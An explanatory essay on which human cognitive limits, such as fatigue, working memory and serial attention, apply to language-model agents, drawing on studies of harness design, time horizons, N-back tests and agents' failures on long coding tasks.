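# Which Human Cognitive Limits Apply to AI Systems?

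## What are the human limits, and how does a language-model agent work?

Human cognitive limits are the constraints that the body and brain place on thought. People tire, attend to one demanding task at a time, hold few items in mind, learn slowly and occupy one body. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the same work as people, especially in programming and research. They differ from people in how they store information, how they compute and how many of them one employer can put to work at once, so some human limits may apply to them and others may not. Forecasts of how fast AI systems will improve often assume instead that they share the human limits or have none of them.

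Suppose a company wants to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. It gives the job both to a programmer and to an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can run commands and act on the results. The job takes a skilled person about a week. The programmer reads code more carefully on Monday morning than on Monday evening. She cannot trace a bug and follow a meeting at the same time. She keeps a few variable names in her head and writes the rest down. She spends much of Tuesday learning the quirks of a database she has never used, though she will still remember them next month. When a second urgent job arrives on Wednesday, she has to delay one of the jobs.

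The agent has no working day, so it can run through Monday night. But the log of every command and result keeps growing, and eventually the software around the model has to replace it with a summary. If the summary leaves out an odd date format that turned up in the first hour, the agent may start to corrupt records of a kind it had handled correctly before. Whatever it learns about the new database is lost when the job ends unless something saves it to a file. For the second urgent job, the company starts another agent, which has the same abilities but lacks the first agent's findings.

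### Five limits and three constraints

The programmer's week runs into five limits:

- Fatigue: long effort makes people slower, more careless or less willing to go on, and rest reverses the effect.
- Serial attention: people do one demanding task at a time, and lose time when they switch.
- Working memory: people can keep only a few items in mind while they use them.
- Slow learning and transfer: people need years to master a field, and their skill carries over only partly to the next one.
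- One body: a person is in one place doing one job, and nobody can copy a trained person.

Tom Griffiths, who teaches psychology and computer science at Princeton, has proposed an explanation of where such limits come from. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he argues that the problems human minds have to solve get their structure from three constraints: limited time, limited computation and limited communication. People have finite lives, so they can learn from only a finite amount of experience. All of a person's thinking has to happen in one brain, which nobody can enlarge. And people cannot transfer the contents of that brain directly, so they have to share what they know through speech, writing and demonstration.

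The constraints also make one another worse. A short life would matter far less if a student could copy a teacher's brain, because nobody would have to start from nothing. A small brain would matter less if two people could join theirs. Griffiths writes on his laboratory's website that "human minds do more with less", and he ties each constraint to a strength that developed in response. People learn from small amounts of data, use their mental resources efficiently, and have created strategies and protocols for working together.

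The three constraints mostly don't apply to machines. A developer can train a model on more data than a person could get through in many lifetimes, add processors when a problem needs them, and copy the trained model. Kaj Sotala listed copying as an advantage in a 2012 survey of what digital minds could do better. These advantages depend on how people build and run today's systems, and other systems could lack them. Griffiths considers when machines would face the same constraints as people. A robot that had to learn on the spot, with a small processor and no connection to anything else, would have limits close to human ones.

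The five limits only partly match the three constraints. Working memory and serial attention look like limited computation, and having one body is largely a matter of limited communication. Fatigue doesn't clearly fit any of the three, since a finite brain could in principle run at the same level all day. Slow learning seems to conflict with Griffiths, who counts quick learning among the human strengths, but both descriptions can be true because people need few examples and many years. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on the principles of natural intelligence, notes that one or two examples can be enough for a person to adapt to a new situation, while a language model answers fast only after a massive training stage that can last for weeks. That is still much less time than a person needs to grow up and become a programmer.

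Two systems can perform equally well but have very different limits. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes to measure a system's competence separately from its "constraint proximity", meaning how closely its senses, available actions, energy supply, time scale and memory match a human's. The paper adds that people find many AI failures hard to anticipate because developers train and deploy the systems under non-human conditions. If the programmer and the agent both botch the billing records on Thursday, the errors may look the same in the database but have unrelated causes. Understanding what could cause the agent's error requires knowing what the agent consists of.

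### From a language model to an agent

A language model turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and swaps each for a number. The network then combines those numbers with its weights, the numbers that training has set and that ordinary use leaves unchanged. One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. It yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

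p(next token | all tokens so far; weights)

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In the basic scheme, a 500-token reply takes 500 forward passes.

Unlike a human reader, a language model can process the tokens in its input together, but it has to generate new ones one at a time because each depends on the one before. It can therefore take in a long file much faster than it could write one. Each pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. A model can do more computation on a hard question by producing intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before it answers.

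A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a program called a harness, which builds the model's input, runs the commands in its output and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) prefers to define an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop". A tool is anything the harness can operate for the model, such as a web search or a command line. Willison stresses that coding agents can run the code they write and correct its errors, which a model without tools cannot do.

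In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows one small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software. Before the model receives this request, the harness places it at the end of a much longer input, after general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the name of the current folder.

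The first call to the model produces some reasoning and a tool request, in this case to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the request and the printed file to the previous input, and sends it all to the model again. The model now has the file in its input and can request the next action, such as an edit that adds the diagram. The cycle repeats until the output contains a message to the user and no further tool request. In Bolin's example, the user reads that a new diagram of the client/server architecture has been added and replies that it is not bad but lacks a bike shed. A new round then begins with the entire history as input.

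In Codex, every request carries the full history, because the service that runs the model does not rely on any stored record of earlier requests. Van Duijn and colleagues title one of their sections "LLMs are Memory-less Functions" (LLM is short for large language model). An agent appears to remember Monday's work on Tuesday because the harness sends Monday's text again.

Because each call resends the whole history, the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000, and the hundred calls together carry 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation. Bolin explains that when the new input begins with exactly the old one, the service can reuse its earlier work, so the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.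 The Codex harness therefore usually adds a correction at the end of the history instead of changing the earlier text.

Caching does not keep an agent from running out of room. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens, including both input and output, that it can take into account in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and fill the window. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the user had to request compaction, and the model wrote a plain summary. Codex now compacts automatically past a set number of tokens, and the replacement includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Users cannot read that item, so they cannot check what has been lost.

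A model also recalls the information in its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, well before the window is full. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns developers about this "context rot" in a guide. The maximum input and the worsening recall both constrain what a model can use at one time, though the limit is far higher than the human one and may work quite differently. *Less is More* is therefore too quick to say that current AI "does not have this type of constraint". The paper traces the narrowness of human working memory to the brain's tight energy budget and points to AI's ability to synthesise thousands of texts, which no person could do in one sitting.

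Because the weights stay fixed in use and each request includes its own history, one set of weights can run as many agents at once as the hardware allows. These agents start with identical abilities but share no experience. If one finds something in the billing database, that information reaches another only if a harness passes the text along. Unlike a person, who remains one individual and is changed by learning, an agent that finds something out only gains a few more lines in its context window. The weights it shares with the other agents don't change.

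### Time horizon

Hours of running time are a poor way to compare such a system with a programmer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore measured tasks by how long they take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One of nearly an hour asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules left for the solver to infer from examples. An eight-hour one asks for a large speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, AI agents attempted each one about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to every agent's successes and failures:

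p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time needed by people who completed the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The agent's time horizon, h, is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. For o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Public models have since gone well past a full working day. The horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, which would put o3's at roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

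METR, the research group where most of the paper's team worked, maintains a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that spends much of its length correcting misreadings of the measure. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. At a 50% success rate, an agent's chances still vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a worker who simply wears out after two hours, because task length alone would then determine success.

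An agent's time horizon also depends on the people it is compared with, who were skilled but new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on real changes to their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. By that ratio, a job that takes an outsider forty hours could take a maintainer about two to eight. An agent with a forty-hour horizon would then match the maintainer only on jobs that take the maintainer that long.

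The measure also deliberately excludes the gains from running many copies of an agent. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could split them up. The intended kind of long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Time horizon therefore tests whether an agent can sustain a line of work and build on it. It is a poor guide to how much a company gains from running a thousand agents on separate jobs.

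### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how fast it would be, and much of their disagreement is about AI research itself. If AI systems can do the work of the people who build them, each generation can help produce the next, and the rate of progress then depends on how fast these systems do research.

The five limits partly set the pace of human research, so each could affect whether AI research keeps to that pace or exceeds it. Without fatigue, a researcher who worked equally well at every hour could work all 168 hours of the week instead of the standard 40, doing 4.2 times as much work without thinking any faster. Humans are also limited to one body each. A laboratory that wants another experienced researcher has to find or train one, which takes years, whereas running another instance of a model takes only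 spare hardware. Limits on memory and learning could instead hold AI research to a human pace. If agents lose track of a project that runs for months, or finish it without retaining what they learned, people would have to provide the continuity, and the work would wait for them to read, decide and sleep.

Forecasters will expect too slow a takeoff if they wrongly assume that agents share a human limit, and too fast a takeoff if they overlook a limit that agents do have. The size of either error depends on what else slows the research. An agent that never sleeps gains its factor of 4.2 on the time researchers spend thinking and writing code, but it can't shorten an experiment that needs three days of computing.

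## How can a shared limit be told apart from a projected one?

Projection means attributing a limit to an AI system because people have it, without evidence from the system. The opposite error is to assume that a system lacks a limit because it lacks the cause of that limit in people. For example, an agent has no body to wear out, but this does not show that its work will stay equally good over a long day, because something else could make it worse.

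Whether an AI system can be assumed not to tire depends partly on whether it carries a record of earlier work into later tasks. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that boredom, mental fatigue and burnout hold people back, and that an artificial general intelligence might not need to have boredom built into it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to comparing people with machine-learning systems, assumes that an algorithm "doesn't tire" however many trials it runs. That assumption is safe for the guide's own example, a program that picks out pedestrians in street scenes, because the program processes each image separately. It may not hold for an agent, which reaches its hundredth command with the record of the previous ninety-nine in its input.

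Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related pair of mistakes about abilities. Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to a model too easily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing an ability because it does not work in a recognisably human way. Projecting a human limit onto a model fits neither label neatly, because it treats the model as more human than it is and also underrates it, so a researcher who guards only against overrating the model will miss this mistake.

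### Four verdicts

An AI system can share a human limit, lack it, imitate it, or have an analogous but different one. Deciding which is true requires evidence about the symptom, its cause and what relieves it.

| Verdict | Symptom | Cause | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Appears in a fair test | Works as it does in people | What helps people also helps the system |
| Absent | Does not appear, even where a non-human cause could produce it | None | None needed |
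| Different analogue | Appears, and resembles the human one | Works differently | Other remedies |
| Imitated | Appears | The model reproduces human behaviour it learned in training, though nothing prevents it from doing better | Different instructions or training |

A billing agent might begin to corrupt dates in an odd format that it handled correctly that morning. If it can hold only a few facts at once, and grouping them helps as it does for people, the limit is shared. If the harness dropped the format from its summary, and writing the format in a file fixes the problem, the limit resembles the human one but works differently. If the agent apologises for losing track but can state the format perfectly when asked, it is imitating forgetfulness.

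To tell whether a limit "works as it does in people," researchers have to compare algorithms, meaning the steps by which each system processes information. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recommend this comparison for mental capacities. They point out that if the definition of a capacity includes its physical material, a silicon system lacks it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. The same problem would arise if the definition of a limit required neurons.

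### What makes a comparison fair

Failing a test is evidence of a limit only if the test gave the system a fair chance to use the ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Better tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tract can't produce speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

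Firestone draws three rules from studies of image recognition:

- Give machines human constraints. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
- Give people machine constraints. Some classifiers label abstract patterns "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
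- Fit the task to each system. People's recognition of a cropped photograph collapses below a certain size, while a classifier's seemed to fade gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen to suit the classifier, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

Some differences remain after such corrections. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone considers this a real gap in those networks.

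Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a language model's failure on a test always shows a missing ability. In one case they cite, people beat language models at deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. One experimental model read a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was "too big". It favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more of them. Competing processes inside a network can also cause errors. A small network that had learned a general method of addition kept making mistakes until further training removed the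 answers it had memorised earlier.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test affects a language model's score. To check a model's grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is more correct, or can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Asking is more demanding because the model has to interpret a question about language as well as know the grammar. Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap was widest in small models. The link between this gap and model size was statistically clear for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for questions with a tempting wrong answer. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence of a limit, and an apparent limit that disappears in larger models may have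 been a difficulty with the test.

Comparisons can also go wrong by overrating humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. He estimates that a child learning about a new toy gets tens of thousands of examples, not the single one that critics often contrast with the huge training sets of neural networks. He reasons that human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with the toy supplies 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain replays experiences in sleep. The exact figure is debatable because successive views of one toy are nearly identical, but a count of one is plainly wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the same complaint about grammar tests, where a researcher may excuse people's mistakes as performance errors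 but count a model's mistakes as evidence against its competence.

### What human tests can still predict

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) rejects human tests for AI because psychologists calibrate a test on a human population, and its scores can lose their meaning outside that population. Millière and Rathkopf are more moderate. They concede that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so research has to begin with human categories. But they think researchers should use those categories as a search template and be ready to drop them.

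Human tests can be defended on the practical ground that they predict useful behaviour, whatever they measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) separates construct validity, whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure, from ecological validity, whether its results carry over to real settings. A test could lack construct validity and still help a company choose a model. Scores on different tests tend to rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks by a standard theory of human abilities. A simpler two-factor model fitted acceptably, and they called one factor "Artificial General Ability".

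The defence holds for ranking models but not for diagnosing their specific weaknesses. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Groups of tasks that psychologists believe draw on the same human faculty predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. A poor score on a "working memory" test may therefore suggest that a model is weak overall, but it gives little reason to expect trouble with memory in particular.

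### The N-back dispute

The N-back task shows how important these distinctions can be. A participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N steps earlier. In 2-back, the second K in K, T, K is a match. The participant must remember a short list and keep updating it, and most people do markedly worse by 3-back.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. At each level from 1-back to 3-back they ran 50 sequences of 24 letters, with 8 matches in each. Always answering "no match" would be right two-thirds of the time, so they relied on a measure of sensitivity:

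d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a match correctly reported, and a false alarm is a match reported where there is none. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Someone who catches 69% of matches and raises false alarms on 31% of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. Gong and colleagues set a model's capacity at the N where d′ falls to around 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at 3-back, which they called "strikingly similar" to people, and they suggested that the architecture might impose a fundamental constraint.

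The study's own results leave room for doubt. GPT-4 stayed above the threshold in every sequence at 3-back and was not tested further because of the cost. Six smaller open models did not reliably clear the threshold even at 1-back. If a person failed to notice that a letter had just repeated, an experimenter would suspect that the person had not understood the instructions.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested that suspicion with the same letter sequences. They gave each model a worked example and required it to name the earlier letter before answering, which revealed where it was looking. All eight models were perfect at 1-back. On the harder levels they diverged:

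| Models | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Four weakest | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B, one of the weakest models, almost always named the letter one step back when instructed to name the letter two steps back, so it was doing the 1-back task accurately instead of the 2-back task. Gemma 2 27B began 2-back correctly and drifted into 1-back about halfway through. It gave more 1-back answers when Hu and Lewis inserted such answers into its history, so its early mistakes seem to have led it into the wrong task. Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back, and 72% after seeing examples of every level up to 10-back. Random guessing among the 20 consonants would be right 5% of the time.

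These results refute the claim that language models in general have a fixed capacity of about three. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding explains part of the decline, and Llama still got worse as N rose even though it understood the task. Gong and colleagues could also answer that staying on a task is itself part of working memory, since one theory they cite explains human capacity as the ability to sustain attention against interference. On that view, Gemma's drift is an example of the working memory limit they were testing for.

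Improving a model's performance with an aid does not always settle which limit the model had. When Hu and Lewis had models recite the recent letters before each answer, scores rose sharply, even for the weakest models. Reciting the letters may have refreshed the models' memory, as rehearsal does for people, but the required format also explained the task.

Finding the cause requires intervening inside the network. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small networks directly on N-back, which removes the need for instructions. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, became more spread out as N rose, and they proposed this as the cause of the decline in performance. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested this idea directly in 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion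 parameters. Sharpening the relevant attention barely changed d′. Removing the identity of the non-target letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases, which suggests that those letters interfere with performance. Dispersed attention may therefore accompany the decline without contributing much to it.

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models N-back and other tests of executive function, the processes that hold information, suppress distractions and switch between rules. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers varied the prompts because wording affects scores. The human figures are approximate.

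| Task | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| 3-back | 75% | 67–85% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 53% | 92–99% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 48% | 66–98% |
| Repeat digits in order | About 7 digits | 99–100% correct on 50 digits |
| Repeat digits in reverse | About 5 digits | 0–83% correct on 15 digits |
| Sort cards by a hidden, changing rule | 77% | 12–32% with the instructions people get |
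| Report the middle letter's category despite conflicting neighbours | 93–96% | 40–60% |

A model that repeats 50 digits can store more than three items, so human-like scores on N-back are weak evidence about storage. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness is in control, which includes selecting, updating and ignoring information. They found no link between working memory and control in the models, though in people better working memory tends to accompany better control.

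The evidence for weak control in these models is uneven. On card sorting, healthy adults' most common error is to stick with the old rule after it changes. The models rarely did that because they seldom learned a rule, so their low scores do not mean they resemble people with impaired control. On the middle-letter test, a model can answer correctly without finding the middle letter when every letter calls for the same response. When the neighbouring letters call for a different response, a model that miscounts positions looks distractible. Written reasoning raised one small Llama model's score on these conflicting strings from 47% to 91%, using several hundred tokens per answer, but it could have helped the model to count, to resist distraction or both. Reasoning gave little or no help with card sorting. All these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

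The N-back limit is not "absent", since performance still declines in a model that understands the task. It is also unlikely to be "imitated", because a copy of human behaviour should include human errors. Hou and colleagues found that models, like people, respond more to lures (letters that match at the wrong distance), but also raise far more false alarms than people on ordinary letters. Whether the limit is "shared" or a "different analogue" depends partly on why people get worse as N rises, and as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, psychologists have not agreed on why human working memory is limited.

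## Do AI agents get tired?

Psychologists disagree about why people tire, but tired people do better at the same task after resting. A pause has no such effect on a language model, so AI agents do not have human fatigue. Their work can still get worse during a long job, for other reasons.

### Fatigue in people

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in a shift. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more jumps. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

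Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding work that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes of starting. Among lifeguards, experience changed the size of the decline but never removed it. Long hours also have an effect. Radiologists work more slowly and diagnose less accurately after an overnight shift.

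Researchers disagree about what causes the decrement. According to resource theory, monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention. According to the resource-control account, the supply stays the same, but people's control over it weakens and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Other researchers attribute the decrement to falling arousal, which fits the finding that caffeine and modafinil reduce it but don't eliminate it. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that the feeling of effort signals that something else might be a better use of the mind. Sharpe and colleagues suspect that biology sets a limit that training and motivation can't raise, though they acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive and that motivation helps a little.

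None of these causes has an obvious counterpart in a language model. A model has no arousal that could decline, and its "attention" is a calculation that doesn't weaken with repetition.

A more famous theory of mental fatigue has done poorly in large replications. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, and called its exhaustion ego depletion. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the effect on more than 2,000 people using a common procedure and found it close to zero. A 36-laboratory study in 2021 also found almost no effect. These replications tested short acts of self-control, so they don't count against the vigilance decrement. But they are a good reason to distrust any account that attributes falling performance to a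 depleted inner resource, unless someone has identified that resource.

### What can build up in an agent

A model uses the same weights on its thousandth call as on its first. Given the same text, it produces the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny numerical differences, however busy the hardware has been. As an agent works, the only things that change are the text in its context window and the files, databases and accounts that its actions alter.

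Suppose the billing agent has been running for twelve hours and has begun to make mistakes. If the company gave a new instance of the model a copy of the agent's entire text and the current state of the database, the new instance would make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate. But a rested programmer who took over a tired colleague's notes and half-finished code would not inherit the tiredness.

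The thought experiment also shows that the text and the database are the places to look for the problem. The text may contain errors or may have grown long enough to cause context rot. The database may contain records that the agent converted wrongly at 2 a.m. and has relied on since.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

Neither kind of accumulation is necessary for agents to fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n steps with probability

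P(success) = pⁿ

The chance of success falls quickly even though the last step is no harder than the first:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving the equation for n, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains per step can produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible job ten times as long, even though it looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps.

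Real agents can also correct their errors. If the agent that errs on 1% of its steps repairs nine in ten of those errors, it behaves like one with p = 0.999. The formula is therefore a null model, which predicts how often an agent will fail if it doesn't get worse as it works. To show that agents wear out, a study has to find more failures than the formula predicts.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in 2025. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, its 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long, so the constant-risk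 model overestimated success on short tasks.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale and k describes how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. The estimated k was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of nearly nine minutes at 99% if its risk were constant, but only about half a minute if k were 0.6. Ord warns that the 99% figure is very uncertain, because another curve that fits slightly better predicts a horizon twenty times as long as this one.

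k can hardly be a measure of tiredness. Taken literally, the agents' k of 0.6 means that they become less likely to fail as they go on, which is the opposite of fatigue, but people have an even lower k and they do tire.

The mistake, according to Zhao (2026) in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, is that the curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of hard tasks, with a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour, and easy tasks, with a constant 5% chance. Overall, 27.5% of the runs fail in the first hour, 20.5% of the survivors fail in the second and 14.8% of the remainder fail in the third. The risk appears to fall because runs on the hard tasks fail sooner, leaving mostly easy ones. Zhao proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precise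 the measurements are.

Repeated attempts at the same task help test whether the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as completing a comparable four-hour task once, so requiring four successes out of four should shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four. An analysis that Zhao cites puts the actual factor at about 2.3 or 2.4. A single long task is thus harder than the same amount of short work repeated, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning that the risk rises. Zhao's own estimates agree for five leading models in an older release of METR's data, but in a newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be only a loose guide to difficulty. Only an experiment that runs the same task at several lengths could separate these explanations, and even a confirmed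 rise in risk would not identify its cause.

### Comparing a long job with its parts

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a direct way to look for failures beyond ordinary compounding. An evaluator first tests the agent on each stage of a job separately, from a clean starting point, and multiplies the success rates to predict the result for the whole job. The evaluator then runs the whole job and compares. In their example, an agent makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8, so it should complete all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes them only 10% of the time, the horizon residual is

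Γ = ln(expected / observed) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

The residual is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A residual of 1.41 nats means that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Zero means that compounding alone explains the result, and a negative residual means that the agent succeeds more often than predicted, perhaps because it learns from feedback or repairs its mistakes. Peng and colleagues stress that the residual alone is not enough to identify a cause. To find one, the evaluator needs further runs that clear the history or repair the environment, changing nothing else.

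Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment in *ChainSWE*. They collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which later fixes touch the same code as earlier ones. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some runs, an agent started each bug with a repository (the project's store of code) that already contained the human developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs. In others, it built on its own earlier edits, either in a new conversation or with its previous conversation still in view.

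| Repository | Conversation | Bugs fixed | Whole chains fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | New for each bug | 58.9% | 20.0% |
| Agent's own edits | New for each bug | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| Agent's own edits | Kept throughout | 36.9% | 16.7% |

Starting a new conversation made no difference on average, which suggests that long conversations were not wearing the agents down. Replacing the agent's code with correct code helped a great deal. When GPT-5.5 started from a correct repository, it fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. When it worked on top of its own edits, its rate fell from 63% to 41% to 28%.

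In the whole-chain column, agents that always began from correct code fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains, which can serve as the prediction for the long job. Agents working from their own edits did so in 17.0%, a horizon residual of only 0.16 nats. So most of the damage occurred in chains that the agent had already failed, and agents whose earlier fixes were sound continued nearly as well as before. Working from their own edits, agents fixed about 22% of third bugs, and in roughly three-quarters of those cases they had fixed the whole chain.

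When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent's later edit was right. A well-rested programmer who had left the other three files unchanged would have failed the same test. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have left those files unchanged less often. It also used only chains in which another model could fix more than half the bugs when starting from correct code, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be on a random sample of maintenance work.

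*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences of work, using 98 development goals from seven open-source projects. The agents built each new feature on the code they had already written. The score combines recall, the share of the required new behaviour that the agent delivers, and precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than breakages. Scores on isolated goals exceeded 80%, but the best score on a continuous sequence was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

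Recall and precision diverged as the work went on. The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate to the end, but precision levelled off because old features kept breaking and stayed broken. We would expect a tired worker to add new features more slowly too. Part of the fall also comes from how failures are counted, since a test that an agent breaks early and never repairs can count against it at many later goals. These inherited failures made up a growing share of the total in the late stages.

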